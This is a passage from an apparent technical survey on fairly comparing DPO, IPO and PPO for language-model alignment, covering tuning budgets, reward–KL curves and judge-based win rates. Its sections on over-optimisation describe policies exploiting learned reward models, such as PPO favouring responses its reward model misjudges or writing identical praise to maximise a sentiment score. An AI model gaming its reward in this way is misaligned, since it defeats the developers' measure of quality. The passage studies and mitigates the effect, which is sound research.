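Even a purely offline comparison can depend on the data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 open models and tested different rules for selecting the two to compare. They then trained Tulu 3 8B, an open SFT model, on the resulting datasets with DPO, IPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that drops the reference model and adjusts for response length.

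The table gives the average improvement over the starting model on four benchmarks, in percentage points:

| How the pair was selected | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| Best of four responses and a random one of the other three | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| A large Qwen model's response over a small one's | 13.7 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
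| DRTS: one response predicted to be good, one predicted to be bad | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| InfoMax: the pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |

The best rule depends on the loss. The Qwen pairs worked best with DPO but did relatively badly with IPO, for which DRTS was best. Which loss does better also depends on the rule. IPO beat DPO by 7.7 points on random pairs but lost to it by 3.9 on the Qwen pairs, so a study that used only one of these datasets could have favored either loss, depending on which dataset it used.

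However, most of this variation comes from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. Scores changed much more on it than on the other three benchmarks. If we average only those three, DRTS ranks first for all three losses, although its lead is sometimes very small. IPO also loses its advantage on random pairs, improving by 2.7 points while DPO improves by 3.6. The data may still suit some losses better than others, but the evidence for this is weaker than the overall averages suggest.

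The settings may have contributed too. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings for each loss on the original UltraFeedback pairs, then reused them on the new datasets. With IPO on the InfoMax pairs, GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.8% to almost zero. A drop that large could mean the settings did not suit the data, and retuning might have prevented it.

DRTS did well by pairing good responses with much worse ones. On a five-point scale, the judge gave its preferred responses an average of 4.75 and its rejected ones 1.97. Another rule selected better preferred responses (4.86) but paired them with rejected responses that were nearly as good (4.68), and training on those pairs produced almost no improvement, whichever loss was used. Tang and colleagues found that a larger difference between the two responses did not help by itself. Their strongly contrasting pairs came from policies that had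 already moved away from the SFT model, which may explain the disagreement.

A controlled test could separate these two properties by independently varying the difference in true reward between the responses and their probability under the starting model. For example, one dataset could contain probable responses and another improbable ones, with the same large reward difference in both. If DPO does better on one dataset and IPO on the other, the experimenter should report both results instead of averaging them to pick a single winner.

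## Tuning each method fairly

A comparison can be unfair even when both methods train on identical data, because the experimenter has to choose settings for each method and poor choices can reverse the ranking. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter model on APPS, a collection of programming problems with test cases. A basic version of PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems within five attempts, while an iterative version of DPO solved 34.2%. Three changes to PPO's configuration then raised its score to 44.4%, which put it ahead of DPO.

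The same thing happens among offline losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned ORPO and ASFT, two relatives of DPO that score a response by its odds, without a reference model. Neither originally had a β. With β fixed at 1 and only the learning rate tuned, ORPO's win rate on a summarisation task was about 39 points higher than ASFT's. Tuning β as well reduced the lead to 3 points (90.2% for ORPO, 87.2% for ASFT).

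### A procedure for equal tuning

1. Give every method the same number of trials, where a trial is one training run with one combination of settings. Pilot runs count.
2. Search each method's own range of β or τ, in steps that multiply (0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and so on), together with its own learning rates. If the best value lies at the end of a range, extend the range and give the other methods the same number of extra trials.
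3. Choose the settings on validation prompts, then grade the chosen policy once on separate test prompts.
4. Choose the checkpoint by the same rule for every method.
5. Report the average of the best three settings as well as the best one.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials is awkward because PPO has more settings than DPO or IPO, including a second learning rate for the value network. A grid with only two values for each of five settings takes 32 runs. Random search works better here because 18 random combinations have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 15%, however many settings vary.

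The same number of trials can also take very different amounts of compute. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' study, each run took three to six hours on eight A100 processors, so 18 trials of one offline loss took roughly 18 to 36 GPU-days. If PPO needs about fourteen times as much compute, as in *Tulu 3*, its 18 trials would take 250 to 500 GPU-days. Tuning on a smaller model would take less compute, but Mahadik's results suggest that the best learning rate for that model would be wrong for the larger one. An experimenter who doesn't have enough compute for equal trials should at least report how many each method had.

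Validation prompts matter because the best score in a search is partly luck. If all settings of a method were equally good, and each measured score had an independent random error of about 0.8 points, the best of 7 scores would overstate the method's quality by 1.1 points on average, and the best of 36 by 1.7. The real bias is usually smaller, because runs graded on the same prompts share some of their errors. Scoring the chosen setting on a fresh set of test prompts removes this bias.

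In a controlled test, experimenters must also decide whether to use the true reward to choose each method's settings. Using it on the validation prompts is simple and shows the best each method can achieve, but it gives every method help that a real developer would not have. Repeating the selection with a learned judge would show how much that help matters. Tang and colleagues' results with online policies show that accuracy on held-out preference labels is not a safe alternative for choosing settings.

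### The most thorough comparison of offline losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight offline losses, including DPO and IPO, after the same SFT stage. For the chat experiments, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. In a separate test on the 8B model, 10% of the SFT data was enough for every method to reach at least 95% of the score it got with all the data.

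They tried at least six values of β for each loss and planned four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The table shows the best result for DPO and IPO, with the β or τ that produced it:

| Model and task | Measure | DPO | IPO | Best β, DPO | Best τ, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries | win rate against reference summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3B, chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 | 0.001 |
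| Llama 8B, chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Llama 8B, chat | ArenaHard | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics | mean of six benchmarks | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | mean of six benchmarks | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard each use a language model to judge answers to a set of chat prompts. The AlpacaEval figures here are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

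IPO leads in three rows and DPO in three, and no difference exceeds 1.4 points. The summarisation test used 500 prompts, so its 0.2-point difference is a single prompt. On Mistral, the winner depended on the benchmark. IPO had the highest AlpacaEval score of the eight losses, at 24.5%, but on ArenaHard it scored 15.9% against 22.3% for SimPO.

On Llama 8B, the best β for DPO was about 0.003 and the best τ for IPO was 0.001, both far below 0.1, the default given in Mintlify's *dpo trainer* documentation. On Qwen 7B, 0.1 was the best β tested for DPO, so no single default would have been best for DPO on both models. DPO's best β was always 2 to 10 times IPO's best τ, as we would expect, since equal values regularise the two methods differently.

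The study still departs from the procedure above in several ways. On Llama 8B, DPO and IPO each had 18 combinations of settings in the main grid, because the researchers dropped the lowest learning rate after results worsened as the rate fell. A pointwise loss called NCA had 36, while SimPO had only 7. The best learning rate for both DPO and IPO was the highest tried on Llama 8B and the lowest tried on Mistral, so a wider range might have improved either method. The headline AlpacaEval scores are the highest in each grid, so the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the settings and to evaluate them.

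The researchers also report the average score of each method's three best settings, which changes the ranking. ORPO had the highest single AlpacaEval score on Llama 8B (28.3%), but its top-three average was only 25.7%, the lowest of the four pairwise losses. IPO averaged 27.1% and DPO 26.2%. On Llama 3B, DPO and IPO both averaged 11.2%. A developer who can run only a few trials may care more about these averages than about each method's best single score.

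### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The largest difference in the study was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO or ORPO, depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses. A pointwise loss, such as ASFT, NCA, APO-Zero or Cal-DPO, has separate terms that push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down.

On Llama 8B, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points higher than the pointwise losses on AlpacaEval and 4.9 points higher on ArenaHard. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight methods, choosing the four pairwise ones gave the largest lead over the remaining four on all four chat measures. The pairwise methods' AlpacaEval scores differed by at most 1.4 points. The pairwise advantage was much smaller on Llama 3B, at 0.5 and 1.4 points. In mathematics, it was clear at 14 billion parameters but not at 7 billion.

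Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that some prompts have higher scores than others for all their responses. Suppose the preferred response scores 3 and the rejected one 1. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference at 2, so a pairwise loss does not change. A pointwise loss does, and minimizing it now strongly pushes down the rejected response's score of 11, even though the pair is already in the right order. They argue that this takes up capacity the model could have used for pairs it still orders wrongly.

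They tested the idea on small networks with one to eight hidden units, averaging over 1,000 seeds. When they added the same bonus to both responses for half the prompts, the pairwise losses did better at intermediate network sizes. The difference disappeared in larger networks and never appeared without the bonus. This supports the mechanism in a toy setting, but the evidence for real models is less direct, since a measure of prompt-level bias separated the two families on Llama 8B but gave mixed results on the 3B model.

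The choice between DPO and IPO may matter little in practice once both are well tuned. We can't extend that conclusion to RLHF, because the study did not include it.

### Tuning the reinforcement learning arm

Xu and colleagues' study is the most useful example of how to tune PPO because it started with batches of 64 responses and added changes one at a time, showing the effect of each. The study scores dialogue with a reward model that none of the methods trained on, and programming by the share of problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

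| Configuration | Dialogue (7B) | APPS introductory, 5 attempts (34B) | APPS competition, 5 attempts (34B) | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts (34B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

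An advantage is how much an outcome exceeds the value network's prediction. Normalising advantages within a batch gives them an average of zero and a standard spread, so the size of an update depends less on the scale of the reward. Larger batches (512 responses by default in this study) average out more of the noise in each update.

The third change replaces the frozen reference model with one that slowly follows the policy. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. But a moving reference also changes the objective, because the KL penalty now mainly limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions, and the policy can drift far from where it started. A controlled comparison should therefore leave this change out or allow DPO and IPO a moving reference too. Leaving it out would do little harm to PPO's results on the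 introductory problems, where PPO had already reached 42.3% without it.

The table also shows that bad tuning can go unnoticed on an easy task. On dialogue, basic PPO scored far above DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678), and the three changes added only 0.012. On APPS, the same basic configuration made the model much worse than it was before PPO.

### How well did DPO do in the same study?

Xu and colleagues argue that tuning alone does not explain DPO's weakness. Their proof uses the coverage problem described earlier, in which DPO can favour responses outside the preference data. They illustrated it with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, one of them correct. They used small networks for the policy and the reward model, and preference data that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some uncovered responses, in one case from 0.11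 to 0.23. The reward model also scored uncovered responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. The example shows that the problem can occur after ordinary training, but not how often it does.

They then looked for the problem in Llama 2 7B, using a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. Starting from a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5%. Further SFT on safe responses from the preference dataset brought the starting model closer to the preference data. DPO's safety rate then rose to 71.8%, and PPO's barely changed.

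Removing pairs where both responses were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate to 80.8% and made its answers more helpful. Also removing pairs where both were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell sharply. PPO lost even more helpfulness when both kinds of pair were removed, apparently because its reward model then learned only about safety, and refusing to answer is always safe. Iterative DPO, which trained on fresh responses labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9% safety but was still much less helpful than PPO.

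These experiments support the claim that DPO depends heavily on how well the data match the starting model. The paper's main safety comparison is harder to interpret because its DPO figures for Llama 2 match the run with both filters and extra SFT, while its PPO figures match the unfiltered run from the Alpaca model. PPO's large advantage in helpfulness therefore comes from comparing runs with different data and starting models.

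GPT-4 compared PPO and DPO responses to 100 dialogue prompts. It preferred PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO, 45 to 29.

The programming results are more striking:

| Model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
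| Code Llama 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Code Llama 34B, CodeContest | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The CodeContest row allows ten submissions, chosen from 1,000 attempts using public tests. PPO beat iterative DPO every time, although at 7B it was slightly worse than SFT alone. Standard DPO solved no CodeContest problems and often wrote meaningless code.

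But DPO received much less tuning. Xu and colleagues used a single learning rate, 10⁻⁶, and β = 0.1, and varied only the batch size. In a separate check on dialogue and APPS, they tried β between 0.05 and 0.2 and found little change for DPO. They did not vary the learning rate in that check or try the much smaller β values that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat models. They also ran PPO for 16 passes over the programming data and chose the best checkpoint on validation problems, but ran DPO for only one pass because it was getting worse. Since the DPO model ended up writing meaningless code, its settings are the first thing to suspect. The data differed too, because PPO received test results for every program it wrote, while standard DPO learned from fixed pairs.

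Later studies only partly agree with these findings. PPO's lead was much smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and absent in *Tulu 3*. The benefit of fresh responses has held up well. However, Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online DPO did about as well as GRPO on mathematics, which contradicts the claim that iterative DPO remains unsatisfactory on hard tasks. None of these studies repeats the programming experiments with a well-tuned DPO.

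### One setting for every method

Giving every method the same settings seems fair and takes much less compute than tuning each one. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights into Alignment*, where they compared four offline losses (DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO) on Mistral 7B. They used β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 8 and one pass over the data for every run. They concluded that KTO was consistently the best of the four.

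Their results for DPO and IPO show how little a single setting can establish. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the order depended on the starting model:

| Starting model | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 30.6% | 31.3% |
| Pre-trained only | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 38.1% |

IPO may be unsuited to a model that has had no SFT, or τ = 0.1 may have been a bad choice for that model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a search over τ for each starting model.

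The fixed settings may also explain why all four methods in the paper did best on MT-Bench with only 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. With batches of 8, one pass over the full set takes nearly 7,900 updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues used batches of 128, so their pass over a similar dataset took about 480. Saeidi and colleagues' longer runs may have taken too many steps at that learning rate.

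Errors in the paper affect the rankings too. In one table, DPO's average on seven reasoning tests is 65.64, the lowest of any method, including SFT alone. The seven scores in that row average 68.29, which would put DPO second, behind KTO at 68.83. The printed number is identical to DPO's average in a different table, so it is probably a copying mistake. The MT-Bench results for the instruction-tuned model are also inconsistent, with KTO best in the text but IPO ahead in the table, 7.60 to 7.51.

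### When the code changes the method

Even a careful hyperparameter search can't make up for a mistake in a method's loss. IPO had early problems of this kind in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library. The release note *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss* announced IPO as a new option in the library's DPO trainer. A later one, *DPO important fixes*, reported that the developers had fixed "issues with respect to IPO loss" and that results were now consistent. In March 2024, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* still recommended using the development version of TRL for IPO because of "a discrepancy". It also reported that in Hugging Face's own tests, IPO helped a Zephyr model but not an OpenHermes model.

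The IPO loss requires the sum of a response's token log-probabilities, but supervised training code often uses their average, and *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) defines the usual supervised loss that way. Reusing such code for IPO is an easy mistake to make, and it changes what τ means.

Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and τ = 0.1, which sets the target gap at 5. With sums, this is the total gap, while with averages it is the gap per token, or 1,000 in total. Averaging at τ = 0.1 is therefore equivalent to summing at τ = 0.0005, which is far weaker regularisation.

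If the responses differ in length, no change of τ can make the two versions equivalent. For example, if training has raised the log-probability of a 300-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected response by 30 each, the summed gap is zero. The averaged gap is 30/300 − 30/100, or −0.2, so the averaged loss treats the pair as wrongly ordered.

This could help explain why published advice on τ conflicts. Gorbatovski and colleagues used sums for IPO, and their best τ values for chat were about 0.001. Devanathan and colleagues' results suggested that IPO needed stronger regularisation than τ = 0.1 provides. If their code used averages, the two findings would be much easier to reconcile. Saeidi and colleagues trained with TRL too, so the meaning of their τ = 0.1 depends on the version they ran.

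A small test can catch this kind of error before the expensive runs begin. It uses two responses of different lengths, with 75% of the labels favouring one of them, and trains with IPO at τ = 0.1 until the loss stops falling. If log-probabilities are summed over tokens, the gap should settle at 2.5. In a similar check for DPO at β = 0.1, the gap should settle at about 11.

### Tables compiled from other papers

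Readers often meet these methods in a table that collects scores from many papers. Such a table can look like a controlled experiment when every row names the same base model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* includes one that appears to provide the missing three-way comparison, on Llama 3 8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard | Paper cited for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 28.4% | 31.2% | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
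| DPO | 25.1% | 27.8% | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 |
| IPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | Azar and colleagues, 2023 |

None of these papers can be the source of the numbers. Llama 3, ArenaHard and the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2 that the table uses all came out in 2024, and Azar and colleagues did not train a language model. The survey runs no experiments, so the scores have no identifiable origin, and nothing shows that the three rows share an SFT model, a dataset or a tuning budget. The scores should not count as evidence that PPO beats DPO or that DPO beats IPO.

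The quickest way to check a compiled table is to open the paper cited for each row and look for that model and benchmark. If both are there, the next step is to compare the scores before preference training. The survey lists its SFT baseline at 15.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while Gorbatovski and colleagues' 8B model started at 10.3%. This 4.9-point gap is larger than any difference between PPO, DPO and IPO in the survey's table.

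## Measuring reward against distance from the starting model

Even after equal tuning, a single score for each method can give the wrong ranking. RLHF, DPO and IPO all trade reward against KL divergence from the reference model, and the regularisation strength determines where on that trade-off a run ends up. A higher score may therefore come from a better method or from a run that moved further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues note in the DPO paper that slightly more reward at a much higher KL divergence is not necessarily desirable. A fair test compares the true reward each method reaches across a range of KL divergences.

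Distance from the starting model is worth measuring even when the true reward is known, because a scoring rule rarely covers everything that matters. A policy rewarded for positive film reviews could score near the maximum by writing the same line of praise about every film. KL divergence is a rough measure of how much the policy has changed in other ways.

### Two methods that swap places

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and two methods, A and B, have learned different scores for them:

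| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Score learned by A | Score learned by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 38% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broken | 1% | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A is right about everything except the broken response, which it overrates. B recognises only the excellent one. Each method then finds the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for its own scores, multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(score/β) and rescaling them to sum to one. Varying β gives these results:

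| KL divergence | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true reward | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| B, true reward | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Best possible | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| A, learned score | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

A has the higher reward at a KL of 0.5 or less, and B has the higher reward at 1 or more. A improves quickly at first because good responses are already common, so shifting probability to them adds little KL. By a KL of 2, half of A's responses are broken. Using the same β for both methods would not put them at the same distance from the starting model. At β = 0.25, A has a KL of about 1.4 and B about 1.0.

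The "best possible" row uses the true rewards as the scores. No policy can achieve a higher true reward at the same KL, so this row is a useful check on any method that trains directly on the true reward.

### Tracing the curve

1. Train each method at several regularisation strengths, over a range wide enough that the methods' KL values overlap.
2. Save checkpoints throughout each run.
3. For each checkpoint, sample responses to held-out prompts and score them with the true reward.
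4. Estimate the KL divergence from the same responses, by averaging log π(y|x) − log ref(y|x).
5. Compare the methods only at distances that both of them reached.

The responses in the fourth step must come from the policy being measured, at a sampling temperature of 1. Responses from the training data, or samples that leave out unlikely tokens, would measure something else. The estimate can also be noisy. If the difference in log-probability has a standard deviation of 8 across responses, 256 responses give a standard error of 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues instead summed the KL divergence at each token, which can be computed exactly from the two models' next-token probabilities. This usually reduces the noise.

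Changing β can also change how fast DPO learns, which *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) addresses. At the start of training, the slope of DPO's loss with respect to the log-ratio gap has magnitude β/2, so a β ten times smaller gives gradients ten times smaller. For IPO the magnitude is 1/τ, so a smaller τ gives larger gradients. Optimisers that rescale gradients remove much of this effect, but retuning the learning rate at each regularisation strength is still safer.

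The points on published curves represent different things. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), each point is the final checkpoint of one DPO run at one β, which leaves out anything a developer could gain by stopping early. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compares a method called DAR with online RLHF baselines and finds that DAR has the better curve on all three datasets. But DAR penalises distance from both the starting policy and the current one, and its curve uses a weighted mix of the two distances. If the policy is closer to its recent version than to the starting policy, the mix understates how far DAR has moved from the start. A comparison should measure every method's distance from the same frozen model.

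Curves can also show that two methods perform about equally well. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) plotted curves for PPO and a new algorithm by varying the KL penalty, and the differences between the two smoothed curves appeared to be mostly noise.

### The film-review experiment

Rafailov and colleagues used this kind of curve in 2023 to compare DPO with PPO. The task was to write a positive continuation of a film review, given its first two to eight tokens. The policy was GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs per opening, which gave 150,000 pairs.

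The researchers trained DPO on these pairs at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They trained PPO against a reward model fitted to the same pairs, with target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12. They also ran PPO on the classifier's own scores, once with a standard library's settings and once with their own version, which normalised the rewards and was tuned further. There were 22 runs, including the simpler baselines, and the researchers measured the policy's true reward and KL every 100 steps.

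DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, beating even PPO trained on the true reward. DPO and PPO used the same network, and no policy that this network can represent should get more reward than the optimum of the true-reward objective at the same KL. PPO must therefore have stopped well short of that optimum. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, but it does not show that DPO would beat a well-optimised PPO.

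Early comparisons were often criticized for using weak PPO baselines, and Xu and colleagues' tuning experiments on dialogue and programming support that criticism. It applies only partly to the film-review experiment, where Rafailov and colleagues' PPO already used large batches (1,024 samples), one of the changes that helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) repeated the experiment, giving PPO the true reward at four penalty strengths, and DPO again had the better curve. The paper also tested measures of distance other than the usual KL divergence. For several of them, PPO did better with the penalty in its loss than in its reward, apparently because a fluctuating penalty made the value network harder to train.

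The reward model matters too. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports these scores for positive sentiment on the same kind of task:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 89.6 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 91.8 |
| DPO | 95.0 |
| PPO with a pessimistic reward model | 98.3 |

A pessimistic reward model gives cautious scores to responses that its data do not cover well. Using one raised PPO's score from below DPO's to above it. But that version of PPO had no KL penalty, and the table doesn't include distances from the starting model, so the higher score may have come with a much larger change in the policy.

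### Over-optimisation

Method A in the example shows over-optimisation. Its learned score rises all the way to a KL of 2, while its true reward peaks near 0.5 and then falls. A developer who could see only the learned score would keep training.

In their experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues found that the shape of the true-reward curve depends on how the policy is optimised. For reinforcement learning, the gain over the reference model follows

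gain = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The same rise and fall appeared under DPO and IPO in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study, described earlier. The study's third loss, SLiC, penalises a pair only until β × gap reaches 1, and it over-optimised much as DPO did.

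The researchers tested all 63 combinations of loss, model size and β at four intermediate checkpoints and at the end of training. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model at the same β, and their win rates were the lowest and began to decline almost immediately. The researchers saw similar declines for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on dialogue data.

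Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. If the quadratic in d starts from zero gain, it predicts that the benefit disappears at 4 times the KL of the peak, while the formula predicts 7.4 times. The fitted curves therefore summarize the tested distances reasonably well but are a poor guide to larger ones.

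The study had no known true reward and relied on GPT-4 to judge the summaries. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip could be chance. All the runs used one learning rate. The study also had no RLHF arm, so it doesn't show whether RLHF over-optimises sooner or later than DPO.

Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response was clearly related to the win rate, so they were little help in predicting a decline. An experimenter has to sample and grade responses during training to know when to stop.

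### When PPO exploits its reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, studied why PPO over-optimises. They trained an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, used it to relabel 30,000 pairs, and fitted smaller reward models to the new labels. They then used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, an open instruction-following model, against these smaller reward models.

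They sorted PPO's responses by whether every token might plausibly appear in the reward model's training data. In one run, the learned reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons involving plausible responses but only 58% of those involving implausible ones, not far above chance. Two more runs gave similar results. Implausible responses became more common as training continued, so PPO trained increasingly on unreliable scores.

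Their remedy, BSPO, trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. When the policy chooses a token that this model gives a very low probability, the value network learns to assign that token a very low value. PPO with a KL penalty improved the gold reward only near the starting policy, whereas BSPO kept improving it at larger distances.

The paper also includes a comparison with DPO:

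| DPO against | DPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B (starting model) | 65.9% |
| PPO | 62.3% |
| BSPO | 26.3% |

Dai and colleagues attribute PPO's loss to DPO to severe over-optimisation. This is plausible, but their standard PPO had no KL penalty. The study included a version with the penalty but did not compare it with DPO. Stopping training earlier might also have helped PPO. In a separate run judged by GPT-4o, PPO beat the starting model in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 steps but only 46.8% after 158, while its learned reward kept rising.

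These results show that PPO can perform worse than DPO because it exploits its reward model, and that a better-controlled form of reinforcement learning can outperform DPO. They do not show whether DPO is better or worse than RLHF as defined by the KL-regularised objective.

### The probability of the preferred response

The reward-KL curve shows that a policy has got worse but not how its behavior has changed. One useful diagnostic is the probability of the preferred response, which can fall during DPO training.

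Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, illustrated the problem with a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Eight of the responses started at a probability of 12% each, and the other two never appeared in the preference data. At first, DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With longer training, the preferred responses also became less likely, and the lost probability went to the two unseen responses. The network trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 passes, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge makes the effect much stronger than in a normal run.

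They explain it through the loss's gradients. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient with respect to the rejected probability is 300 times as large as the gradient with respect to the preferred one. They argue that DPO therefore mostly suppresses bad responses, and that reward models avoid this because their gradients for the two scores are equal and opposite.

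That contrast is weaker than it looks, because DPO's gradients are also equal and opposite when measured against log-probabilities, which replace scores in its loss. A better explanation, which Yan and colleagues also give, is that preferred and rejected responses share many tokens, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other.

The paper's results on real models do not show that a falling probability is bad. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics, taking the preferred and rejected answers from different sources. GPT-4 graded the results against standard solutions:

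| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Change in preferred log-probability per token (13B, 33B) | Full marks (13B, 33B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 32.2%, 44.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050, −0.003 | 37.1%, 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051, +0.158 | 32.9%, 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | +0.068, +0.002 | 28.3%, 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen 7B | +0.085, +0.057 | 26.8%, 46.6% |

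The preferred responses became less probable only in the first setup, which gave the best scores for both models. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 study, win rates also rose at first as the preferred responses became less probable, and fell only when that probability dropped further. A test should therefore record this probability along with the true reward of fresh samples. If both fall, the model is probably shifting probability to bad responses outside the data.

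### Other measurements

Prompts from outside the training distribution show whether a gain carries over to new tasks. After Baichuan2-33B was trained on dataset solutions paired with its own rejected answers, its rate of full marks rose from 25.7% to 29.2% on the training benchmark's test questions. On a separate mathematics benchmark, the rate fell from 79.5% to 72.2%. Averaging the two benchmarks would hide most of these changes. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues took policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, so DPO's advantage on Reddit posts carried over.

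Measuring response length can reveal whether a policy earns reward by writing more. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, PPO without a KL penalty produced responses that approached the maximum length allowed. The 2024 study found that length explained more of DPO's implicit reward in smaller models, and that adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation. Length also affects the distance axis, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.05 per token, the total is 5 for a 100-token response and 20 for a 400-token response. Reporting KL per token as well as in total shows whether a policy has changed its writing or mainly its length.

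Variety needs its own measurement because policies at the same distance can differ greatly in it. Suppose one policy always gives a single response that had a reference probability of 25%, and another chooses evenly among ten responses that had 2.5% each. Both have a KL divergence of log 4, or about 1.39, but the first has no variety. Entropy, the average of −log π(y|x) over sampled responses, is 0 for the first policy and 2.3 for the second. *Beyond Reverse KL* plots reward against entropy. Lower regularisation generally reduces variety, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, so a fair test should again compare curves.

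To show how much compute an improvement required, the record should include the processor time for training and tuning, the time spent fitting reward models, and the number of responses generated. It should also include the compute needed to run the finished policy. Best-of-n sampling did well in the DPO paper's experiments, but it has to generate n responses to every prompt for as long as the model is in use, whereas DPO and PPO use most of their extra compute during training.

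## Win rates and model judges: studies that trained IPO and PPO side by side

Plotting true reward against KL divergence requires a known scoring rule, which most published comparisons don't have. They instead report win rates, usually against the SFT model, with another model as the judge. Several studies have trained both PPO and IPO from the same starting model and graded them this way. Differences in judges and settings explain much of the disagreement between their rankings.

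### The seventeen-method benchmark

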